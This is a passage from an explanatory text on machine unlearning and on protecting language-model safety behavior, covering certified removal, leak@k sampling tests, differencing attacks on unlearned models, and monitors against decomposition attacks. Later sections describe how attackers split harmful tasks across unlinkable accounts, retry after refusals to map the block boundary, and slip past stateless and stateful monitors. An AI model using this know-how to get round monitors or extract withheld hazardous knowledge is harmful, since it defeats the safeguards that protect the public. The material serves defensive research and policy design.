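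*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people call unlearning. One is removing content from the model, and the other is suppressing it, so that the model still holds the content but doesn't output it.

| Method | Goal | What stays in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch without the data | Removal | Whatever the remaining data teach |
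| Certified unlearning | Removal, within a stated margin | The same, plus a limited trace of the deleted data |
| Further training against the content | Suppression | Often most of the content |
| Filters on requests and replies | Suppression | All of the content |

Only suppression is a form of query restriction, since the company keeps the content and withholds some answers, whereas removal changes the content that can be queried.

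Suppressing a model's outputs would probably not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove the data itself. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman, for instance, must have learned what he looks like. Removing the data, however, may not stop the model from producing similar content. A model retrained without a certain phone number can still generate that number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a developer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, from which the model can learn his appearance.

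### A guarantee about deleted examples

Retraining from scratch without the data removes its influence completely, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. Certified unlearning instead changes the existing model and proves that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, based their definition on differential privacy. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, x the example to delete, and M the deletion procedure. For every set S of possible models,

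exp(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε).

Someone who sees only the new model can therefore learn little about whether x was in the original training data. For each ε, the limit on what they can learn is the same as in differential privacy.

Differential privacy is sufficient but not necessary for this removal guarantee. It limits how much any one example affects the model, so the removal mechanism M can leave the model unchanged. A nearest-neighbor classifier meets the guarantee without being differentially private. It stores its training examples and gives each new item the label of the most similar one, so deleting a stored example removes it perfectly.

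After deletion, a model's weights can be close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that the deleted record was in the training data. Suppose one weight is exactly zero unless a certain person's record was used in training. If deletion reduces that weight from 0.5 to 0.001, the nonzero value still shows that the record was there.

Guo and colleagues therefore use noise to hide what remains. Their method applies to linear models, such as the logistic regression in the loan example. It uses the shape of the training loss to estimate how the weights would change without x, then adjusts them in one step. A random term added during the original training hides the small error this step leaves. The bound on that error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so it works like a privacy budget, and after enough deletions the company has to retrain. For ordinary least-squares regression,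 the step is exact and needs no noise.

The proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. With the added regularization, the loss has a single lowest point, so "the model trained without x" is a definite target. A neural network's loss can have many low points. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that all the earlier theoretical work it cites on certified unlearning assumes convexity.

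Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, dropped this assumption. Their main method first limits the overall size of the weights to C. It then trains the model for T more steps on the data that remain, limits each update to c, and adds random noise to every step. Without regularization, the variance of that noise must be roughly proportional to

(ln(1/δ)/ε²) · (C²/T + γ²c²T),

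where γ is the learning rate and δ is the small extra probability from the relaxed form of differential privacy. The first term falls as T rises, because the noise needed to hide the original difference is spread over more steps. The second term rises, because updates that start from different models can also differ. Ordinary training then restores the model's accuracy. The guarantee compares the result with a model that never had the data and went through the same noisy procedure.

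They tested this by deleting a random tenth of the training images from networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, using ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The larger network reached 50 percent accuracy on a ten-class test after 23 passes through the remaining images, while retraining took 30 passes. In a harder test with 100 classes, they changed only the last layers of a bigger network and reached 60 percent accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. Differentially private training never exceeded 20 percent accuracy on the harder test, even at ε = 50, because its guarantee had to cover all the deleted images as a group.

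These savings are modest, and the networks are tiny. A language model with 8 billion parameters is 400,000 times as large as the 20,000-parameter network. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes harder to use as models grow. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, still describes non-convexity as a key barrier. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) presents provably faster methods, but only with a uniformly convex regularizer.

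Developers of large language models mostly use methods that take less compute and work mainly from the data to be forgotten. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the results of these methods depend on the path training took, which helps explain why they behave inconsistently.

### One document or two hundred

Suppose 200 scientific papers describe how to culture a dangerous virus, and a developer removes one paper's influence from a model and perfectly certifies the removal. The certificate guarantees that the new model matches one trained on the other 199 papers, which would also have learned the technique, so the certificate can be valid while the model retains the knowledge. Differential privacy has the same limit, since it could not stop a published average from revealing Terry Gross's height.

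To remove the technique, the developer would have to delete all 200 papers and every textbook, forum post and translation that describes it. Even then, the model might work out some steps from ordinary biology. Deleting more widely would damage knowledge the model is supposed to have. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries to remove Spiderman by deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue.

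Certified unlearning therefore suits deleting a patient's record or a customer's emails, because the request identifies the training examples to remove. Nobody has a comparable way to identify the training documents that contribute to a model's knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule, so developers have mostly tried to suppress such knowledge.

### Testing whether the information is still in the weights

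The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A developer gives the model the test before and after unlearning. Guessing on questions with four options gives a score of about 25 percent, so a score near that after unlearning suggests success.

A low score can also mean that the model is broken. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model after negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat the correct answers as undesirable. The model scored 26 percent on the biology questions. It chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" more than 90 percent of the time when they added that option, and it produced gibberish when they asked it to answer in its own words.

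Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a test to distinguish hidden information from removed information. They define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model trained on that fact would have slightly different weights. Unlearning removes the fact only if the final weights do not depend on which year was correct. If θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer, this means

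I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate this, they collected facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five groups in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. The facts in the four groups do not reveal the answers in the fifth, so a high score there means the information was still in the weights.

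They tried three unlearning methods on historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The methods hid most of the information but removed little of it. Where unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent, the unlearned model, once retrained, reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For example, if the original scored 70 percent, the unlearned model scored about 62 percent or more.

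The results were different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model in a short extra round of training. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent, which was close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31 percent. Tests that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from a model's main training.

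A high score in this test is strong evidence that information remains, but a low score does not prove that it is gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different way. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, which do not divide into unrelated facts. It requires access to the weights, so it shows what people can do with a model they have downloaded, whereas customers of a hosted model usually have only its replies.

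*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for results like these. The last stage of a model turns its internal state into words, and a developer can make that stage insensitive to a fact that earlier stages still encode. This gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs is clearest for methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs. According to *K-Bench* (2026), these methods preserve the model's general abilities but may leave the knowledge intact.

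### Building a model that never learns the content

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a few steps of further training can undo the effects of current unlearning methods. This was true even when they had trained the model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material. But when they trained a new, randomly initialized model on the outputs of an unlearned one, it acquired the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones.

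In this kind of distillation, knowledge that never appears in the teacher's outputs mostly doesn't pass to the student. Lee and colleagues also describe a version called UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the copy by distillation. They report that UNDO makes unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark as well.

A developer can also filter the data before training. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical because the datasets are so large, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering can give models with public weights safeguards that resist tampering. Filtering avoids having to find a fact in the weights, but the developer still has to decide which documents to leave out.

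### One leak in 300 answers

Suppose an unlearned model reveals a deleted fact in 1 percent of its answers to a certain question. The chance of at least one leak in k independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which for p = 0.01 and k = 300 is about 95 percent. Averaging away a database's noise requires combining many answers, but here a single answer can contain the whole secret.

Most tests of unlearning miss some leaks because they use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model seemed to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but when they sampled its answers repeatedly, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a leak was above 10 percent for 38 percent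 of the questions.

Such a bound allows for leaks the tester might have missed, so it can be well above the true rate. In another experiment, Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to one question. If none had leaked, a tester could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, 300 further answers would have a 58 percent chance of containing a leak. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5 percent, the tester would need about 17,500 answers to that question without a leak.

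Reisizadeh and colleagues turned repeated sampling into a measure called leak@k. If S₁ to Sₖ are scores from 0 to 1 for how much each of k answers reveals, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)],

the expected score of the most revealing answer. They applied it to TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, after teaching a small Llama model about all of them and making it unlearn 20. The table shows how often at least one answer was correct, and how often the model answered correctly about the authors it was supposed to remember.

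| Model | Leak in 1 answer (%) | Leak in 128 answers (%) | Correct on retained authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 88.6 | 36.9 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| NPO with reduced variety | 24.6 | 76.4 | 37.7 |
| PMC | 1.0 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 4.1 | 39.7 |

The retrained model never saw the 20 authors, but with 128 attempts it guessed right 62 percent of the time. Much of what leak@k measures is therefore lucky guessing, and a user who doesn't know the answer may be unable to tell which of the 128 guesses is correct. A leak does more harm when the user can check it, as with a password. NPO scores higher than the retrained model by about 4 percentage points with one attempt and 12 with 128. That difference is real leakage, but it is much smaller than the 74.5 percent score suggests.

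The PMC row also shows why an average leakage rate can mislead. If every answer had a 1 percent chance of leaking, a set of 128 answers to one question would contain at least one leak 72 percent of the time. The measured figure is 15 percent, so the leaks must be concentrated in a few questions. Developers should therefore look at the rate for each question.

Scholten and colleagues proposed the remedy used in the fourth row, which is to train the model to give less varied answers about the forgotten material so that rare leaks disappear. It reduced leakage in their tests, but Reisizadeh and colleagues found slightly more leakage with it than with NPO alone.

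Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, had the best results. During unlearning, it repeatedly samples the model, collects the answers that leak, and trains against those too. A model trained with RULE leaks far less than even the retrained model. This suggests strong suppression, since a model that had never learned the facts would sometimes guess them. The missing guesses could be a clue to what the developer deleted. RULE did much less well on real news articles. Unlearning reduced the leakage score, based on word overlap, from 0.38 to 0.15 for one answer and from 0.97 to 0.68 for 128. The score on retained material also fell, from 0.32 to 0.20.

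Restricting the sampling also helps. When Reisizadeh and colleagues allowed only the most likely tokens that together make up 20 percent of the probability, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of answers. A company could impose such a limit only on a model it hosts, not on copies people run themselves, and it would make replies less varied for every user.

### Subtracting one model from another

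Deletion can expose the very data it is supposed to protect. Take the simplest possible model, which predicts the same salary for everyone, namely the average. For the hospital's 100 employees, that is $61,000. The pharmacist asks the hospital to delete her record, and it recalculates the average for the other 99, which is $60,888.89. Anyone who has both versions can calculate

100 × 61,000 − 99 × 60,888.89 ≈ 72,000,

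which is her salary. This is the subtraction of two database totals again. The hospital removed her record perfectly, and the second average contains nothing about her. The leak comes from the difference between the two versions, which certified unlearning does not cover, because its guarantee concerns someone who sees only the new one.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen et al., 2020) showed that the same danger exists for trained models. Its attack gave an example to both the original and the unlearned model, then used the differences between their outputs to infer whether the example was among the deleted data. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could recover the deleted record itself, almost perfectly for linear regression. The attacks also worked on other kinds of model, including very simple ones that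 would otherwise seem to pose little privacy risk.

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) extended the comparison to language models and found that access to the model from both before and after unlearning makes deleted text easier to extract, even when the unlearning is exact. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that access to both models also reveals more about the data that were not deleted, though it tested only image classifiers.

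The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that an attacker may not have access to the model from both before and after unlearning. For a hosted model, someone would need to have saved suitable answers before the deletion. For a model with public weights, an old download is enough, and the developer can't recall it.

Deleting many records at once should make the comparison less informative. If the hospital dropped 50 employees from its average together, subtraction would give only their combined salaries. But this has the same weakness as a minimum query set size, because someone who knew 49 of the salaries could work out the last. Differential privacy protects better, because a model that barely depends on any one record need not change when that record is deleted. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that differential privacy reduces these attacks but makes the model perform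 worse.

The comparison also has a legitimate use, since people who ask for deletion may want proof of it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the company measure how much less probable the deleted text has become under the new model, and also show that the probability of retained text has hardly changed. They tested 11 unlearning methods on TOFU for this kind of proof, forgetting, usefulness and resistance to leakage, and found that none did well on all four.

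Such a proof shows that the model's outputs have changed, but suppressing information without removing it can also change them. RMU, one method that passed, disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. Deeb and Roger had found that after RMU, the weights still held most of the information the model had learned in its main training.

Tiwary and colleagues' own system improved the average results on all four measures. But it drafts each reply with the original model, which still contains the deleted data, and rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. It may work well as a filter, but a person who was promised deletion could reasonably object that the company is still using their data.

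### What restriction, auditing and noise can do here

Restriction works best for hazardous knowledge in a hosted model. The company can openly say that the model won't explain how to culture a dangerous virus, so a refusal gives away no secret. But the list of people who asked to be forgotten is confidential, and a refusal that appears only for certain names can expose it. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that refusals can reveal what a model has unlearned. Once the weights are public, restriction offers little protection, because users can remove the filters and retrain the model.

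Auditing is more useful before release than afterward. Before release, a developer can sample thousands of answers, repeat the test after retraining the model, and withhold a model that fails. After release, a monitor can look for people who ask the same question hundreds of times, but those people can spread their questions over many accounts. A monitor would also have trouble detecting someone who pieces the knowledge together from many harmless answers.

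Adding randomness to the answers is the weakest option, since an attacker may need only one accurate reply among hundreds. Adding noise to the weights is more promising because it can destroy the information, and further training can then restore much of what the model is supposed to know. Koloskova and colleagues' method takes this approach, with a proof for small networks. UNDO applies the approach to language models but has no such proof.

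For large language models, the safest course is still to leave the material out of training. A company that tracks which documents contain personal data can exclude them from its next model's training data, even if it only suppresses their content in the current model. For hazardous subjects, it has to filter broadly and then test the trained model for hazardous knowledge it learned from the remaining documents.

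## Protecting safety behavior, 2023 to 2026

Suppose a company serves a model that could explain how to culture a dangerous virus but refuses to do so. The company has to hide the harmful knowledge, which is still in the model. It also has to hide the boundary between what the safeguards allow and what they block, because someone who knows where that boundary is can stay just inside it.

When a model refuses to explain the virus, the user learns nothing about the technique but does learn that the model refuses this request. Each refusal or answer thus reveals something about the boundary between what the model will and won't answer. The boundary resembles a system prompt in that it shapes every response and users can learn about it from ordinary use.

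Testers usually test safety behavior with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give answers it normally refuses, and check whether any single reply is forbidden. As with databases, answers that look harmless individually can together reveal one that the company withholds, and this check misses that danger.

### How much an answer gives away

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what a user learns instead of judging each reply. Take a harmful question with a known correct answer. If the user gives that answer a probability of p₀ before talking to the model and p₁ afterward, the impermissible information leakage is

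p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀).

Suppose the question has four options and the user starts by guessing, so p₀ is 25 percent. If the model's replies raise the probability to p₁ = 90 percent, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6, or about 1.15. Multiplying by p₁ gives little weight to changes between tiny probabilities. A rise from 10 to 90 percent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent are both ninefold, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

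Researchers tested the leakage measure on questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, with a filter screening every request and reply. Average leakage was between 0.38 and 0.95 for attempts that typically took six exchanges. The filter averaged at most 0.34 flags per attempt, so it detected little of the leakage.

The matching guarantee is called information censorship, and it has two parameters, k and ε. Over any k exchanges, and for any prior knowledge that the company has allowed for, the expected leakage must be at most ε. Composition works much as it does for a privacy budget. If each answer by itself leaks at most ε, then k answers together leak at most

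kε + a term for the dependence between answers.

The extra term accounts for replies that reveal more together than separately, like the two clues to Terry Gross's height. It is zero if the replies are independent of each other once the correct answer is fixed.

To meet the guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues adapted randomized response, a survey technique related to Warner's method of flipping answers. For each question, the system returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. If L is the most that any single answer could leak, then

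t = ε/L,

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the company allows a total leakage of 1 over 1,000 answers and the dependence term is zero. Each answer then gets ε = 0.001. If the worst answer could leak 0.5, t is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the system lets through 0.2 percent of answers. Someone who asks 1,000 questions gets about two real replies.

Even this total is permissive, because a leakage of 1 can raise a user's guess from 25 percent to about 83 percent. To keep it to 34 percent, the total would have to be about 0.1, and the system would answer one question in 5,000.

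The random choice does not depend on the content of the answer, so an empty reply reveals nothing, like a refusal in simulatable auditing. But honest users get the same empty replies as attackers. Wherever the company uses the mechanism, the service keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness. The company could apply it only to biology questions, but biology students would then get the empty replies too.

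Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism that meets the guarantee, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know is largely separate from the harmful answer, or if the replies make an attacker more confident of harmless conclusions. A student who asks how viruses replicate wants part of what an attacker needs, so no mechanism can answer the student fully without also giving an attacker some of that information.

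The company would also have to know L. An administrator can work out that one record changes a count by at most 1, but nobody has a comparable way to find the largest leak across every possible question to a language model and everything an attacker might already know. The value of k also has to cover everyone who might pool answers. With a total of 1 over a million answers, the system in the example would answer one question in 500,000.

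### Why no filter can check every text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can, in general, pick out exactly the harmful replies. Such a filter would make random refusals unnecessary. They start from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. If some programs do a certain thing and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it does. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can always tell whether a program in a request or a reply is malicious.

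The theorem does not strictly apply to real filters, because it concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory, while real filters handle texts of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that decades of work on virus detection have shown how hard the problem is in practice.

Their other argument does cover texts of limited length. What a text conveys depends on what the reader knows. If two people have agreed that "the meeting is on Tuesday" stands for some other sentence, a third person cannot tell this from the words. Similarly, if a filter allows some texts and blocks others, some code pairs blocked texts with allowed ones, and a reader who has that code can get blocked content from an allowed text. A filter could rule this out for every possible code only by blocking everything.

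The proof assumes that a model can follow any such code without mistakes, which real models often can't. It also rules out only a perfect filter, and one that catches most harmful replies is still worth having. Because no filter can be perfect, Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who gets access and monitoring what users do.

### Monitors that remember earlier requests

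A stateful monitor judges each request together with earlier ones, while a stateless monitor sees only the current request. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested stateful monitors that follow a single user. They first had to build a harder test, because two Claude models with strong safety training answered over 99.9 percent of WMDP questions without refusing. From 4,800 generated candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions that models with strong safety training refuse and weaker models get wrong.

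Their monitor scores each of a user's requests for harmfulness and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to 30. A language model then reads these and decides whether to block the user. A simpler monitor that kept only the latest requests would drop a suspicious request after enough ordinary ones.

Accuracy here is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Including the user's history raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. False alarms became much more common when harmful requests were a small part of a user's history. The monitor also depends on the company being able to trace all of a person's requests to that person.

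A year later, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* and built a monitor that compares requests across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the request to the most similar cluster of earlier requests from all users, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough. When a cluster has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the latest request. The monitor compares each request with a summary of every cluster instead of with every earlier request, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

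The monitor was tested on simulated traffic that mixed ordinary programming work with harmful cybersecurity tasks, each spread over several accounts. A task counts as caught if the monitor blocks at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmful tasks caught (%) | Harmless conversations blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0 | 2.72 |
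| 10 | Stateful | 81.1 to 87.2 | 2.35 to 3.09 |
| 100 | Stateless | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8 | 1.47 |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. For two months, six people with full knowledge of the design tried to defeat it. They found weaknesses that led to improvements. They also found that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people who attempt them tend to reuse variants of the same prompt on different accounts.

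Both monitors did worse as harmless traffic increased, and a real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues say that their 2026 design helps with such attacks but does not solve the problem.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, reported far fewer false alarms with a monitor that uses no account data. It relies on two encoders, programs that turn text into a list of numbers. They trained one to produce similar lists for requests that serve the same harmful aim, even when the topics differ. The other measures ordinary similarity, which keeps the monitor from flagging people just because they ask about related subjects. On 3.62 million requests, TwinGate detected more than 76 percent of harmful aims and blocked fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests.

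### When accounts cannot be linked

In August 2026 Bowen Sun, the lead author of that paper, published a much less hopeful result with other colleagues in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026). They asked what even an ideal monitor could do if the company can't tell which accounts belong together.

A log might contain three requests from three accounts. One person may control all three and plan to combine the answers, or three strangers may each have had their own reason to ask. The log is the same in both cases, so a monitor that uses only the log must treat them alike. Even a monitor that identifies exactly what each answer can be used for cannot determine from the log who will end up with it.

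From this, Sun and colleagues derive how much protection a company can get for a given number of wrongly blocked requests. A harmful task needs several answers, and withholding any one of them stops it. Suppose c honest requests ask for the same thing as the attacker's, and the monitor can't tell them apart. To block the attacker with probability r, it must also block about cr of the honest requests. The cheapest policy picks, for each task, the needed answer that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests for those answers over all tasks, and B the number that the company is willing to block. An attacker who tries once then succeeds with probability

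1 − B/D,

or never, if B is at least D.

The benchmark contains 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. If the AI company is willing to block 1 percent of the harmless requests, or about 114, the attacker still succeeds 94 percent of the time. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 harmless requests, or 17.5 percent.

These figures assume that honest users' accounts are as unfamiliar to the company as the attacker's. If honest requests for the same thing keep coming from accounts the company recognizes, it can answer those and block newcomers, which stops every attack while blocking only about 0.8 percent of harmless requests. Protection therefore depends on how honest requests are grouped. Sun and colleagues also drew many random groupings between these extremes. With 1 percent of harmless requests blocked, the attacker's median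 success rate was 80 percent, and nine out of ten groupings gave rates between 36 and 91 percent.

They then tested ten policies, including no defense. Each policy could deny at most 1 percent of the matched requests (harmless requests for the same functionality) and at most 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The table shows results for an attacker who tries once.

| Policy | Harmful tasks completed (%) | Matched requests denied (%) | Unrelated requests denied (%) |
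|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stateless safety filter | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Clustering across accounts, after Brown and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Matching against known task parts | 93.9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Exact knowledge of each request, shared history | 0 | 22.3 | 0 |
| Monitor told who combines the answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

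The last row is a reference point outside the ten, since no company has that information. The choice between one query log for everyone and a log for each user arises again for the policy with exact knowledge. It stops every attack when all accounts share a history, but it also denies more than a fifth of the matched requests. If each account has a separate history, it denies none of those requests, but every attack succeeds.

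Sun and colleagues found that TwinGate blocked nothing when set to stay within both limits. This probably differs from its original results mainly because the harmless requests were different. Many harmless requests in the TwinGate collection were about something else, whereas every matched request in the new benchmark asks for exactly what an attacker would need.

Sun and colleagues made the new benchmark deliberately severe by rotating which of the matching requests counts as harmful, so that the wording cannot give it away. The benchmark shows what happens if honest and harmful requests are indistinguishable, but not how often they are. Its tasks are synthetic, and public data do not show how people share answers outside a service. Monitors did better when there were fewer honest requests for the same functionality. With only one honest request for each harmful one, the judge with a running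 summary let 40 percent of attacks through on the first attempt, on types of task it had not seen before.

### What a block reveals

The results so far assume an attacker who tries only once. A user who is refused can usually try again, and has learned something from the refusal. The chance of success grows with each attempt, as it did for leaks from an unlearned model. If each attempt to get a needed answer has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, the chance of getting it is 67 percent after five attempts and 99 percent after twenty. With more attempts, the chance approaches certainty unless no attempt can ever pass. If the monitor can't distinguish attackers from honest users, it can block every attack only by refusing both.

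Retries therefore remove the favorable case. With recognizable groups of honest users, the attacker's success rate rises from zero to 37 percent with two attempts and 92 percent with sixteen. In a simulation, an attacker who learned only from whether requests passed succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one who never adapted. The attacker learns from each block what doesn't pass, but the company doesn't learn whether it stopped an attacker or an honest programmer.

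Simulatable auditing kept database refusals from leaking information by making them predictable. The same remedy would keep a model's refusals from leaking harmful knowledge, but it would also reveal which requests the model refuses. A hospital can safely let users predict its database's refusals because its auditor has checked that the permitted answers are safe in combination. Nobody can check this for a model's replies, so knowing what the safeguards allow is useful to an attacker.

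A company can make the boundary between allowed and blocked requests harder to learn by giving less detail about why it blocked a request, though each decision still reveals up to one bit of information. With less detail, honest users can't tell how to rephrase a legitimate request that was blocked.

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defense needs information from outside the log of requests, or limits on what people can do with the answers. The information could come from reliable links between accounts, reputation, payment, trusted reports of outcomes, and credentials that vouch for users without identifying them. Rate limits and costly new accounts would make it harder to retry. To limit use, a company could authorize people only for particular kinds of work, restrict the tools a model can operate, or keep its output inside a controlled environment. All of these measures reduce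 access or privacy for honest users.

### Raising cost and delay

A safeguard can be worth having even if a determined attacker will eventually get past it. Suppose a harmful task needs 20 answers, the monitor blocks 90 percent of attempts, and the company closes the account after every block. The attacker loses an average of nine accounts per answer, or 180 in all. At $20 per account, the task costs $3,600. If an identity check raised the price of a usable account to $500, the task would cost $90,000. Improving the monitor from 90 to 95 percent would only about double the original $3,600, so account checks may raise the attacker's costs more than a better monitor would.

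OpenAI partly relies on this argument. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. For biology, OpenAI worries less about a single reply getting past one layer of defense, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It therefore uses refusals, blocks and bans "to create meaningful friction" in its generally available products.

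For cybersecurity, OpenAI acknowledges that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, and it assesses the risk of whole campaigns as well as single requests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that it sets a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk and uses more context when monitoring high-risk users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that it trained the model to adjust this boundary. Another safeguard combines warning signs of self-harm or violence from several conversations.

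A boundary that varies between accounts also makes feedback less useful, since a request that passes on one account may fail on another. But this works only after OpenAI has flagged an account, so a new account that the company can't link to an old one presumably starts with the ordinary boundary.

OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders access through a separate program. It warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and that it expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wants.

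The value of delay depends on the harm. If an attack on a computer system takes an extra month, the system's owners have another month to fix the flaw. Once someone has pieced together instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions remain dangerous, so delay helps less unless the attacker gives up.

### Which controls are worth their cost

Restriction works best when few honest people need the dangerous answers, as in some areas of virology. A company can check who those people are, give them access and refuse everyone else. The check creates a recognizable group of honest users, the condition under which Sun and colleagues found that protection did little harm to such users. Retries don't help an attacker who can't pass the check. In ordinary programming, where millions of people want the same functions, refusing everyone without approval would make the service useless to most of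 its customers.

Auditing is the better choice there, with monitors that combine requests across accounts. The evidence supports using these monitors to catch attackers who reuse prompts or accounts, and to catch them sooner, but not relying on them against someone with many accounts that the company can't link. Companies that spend money on monitoring should therefore also use checks that make new accounts expensive. They should also test monitors on honest requests for the same things attackers want, because false-alarm rates on unrelated traffic make a monitor look better than it is.

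Perturbation is the only one of the three with a guarantee that covers every way of combining answers, but it is also the least practical. No company could sell a service that answers only two questions in a thousand. Giving vaguer or slightly wrong replies on dangerous subjects instead would mislead the doctor or security engineer who relies on them, while an attacker could ask again and compare the answers.
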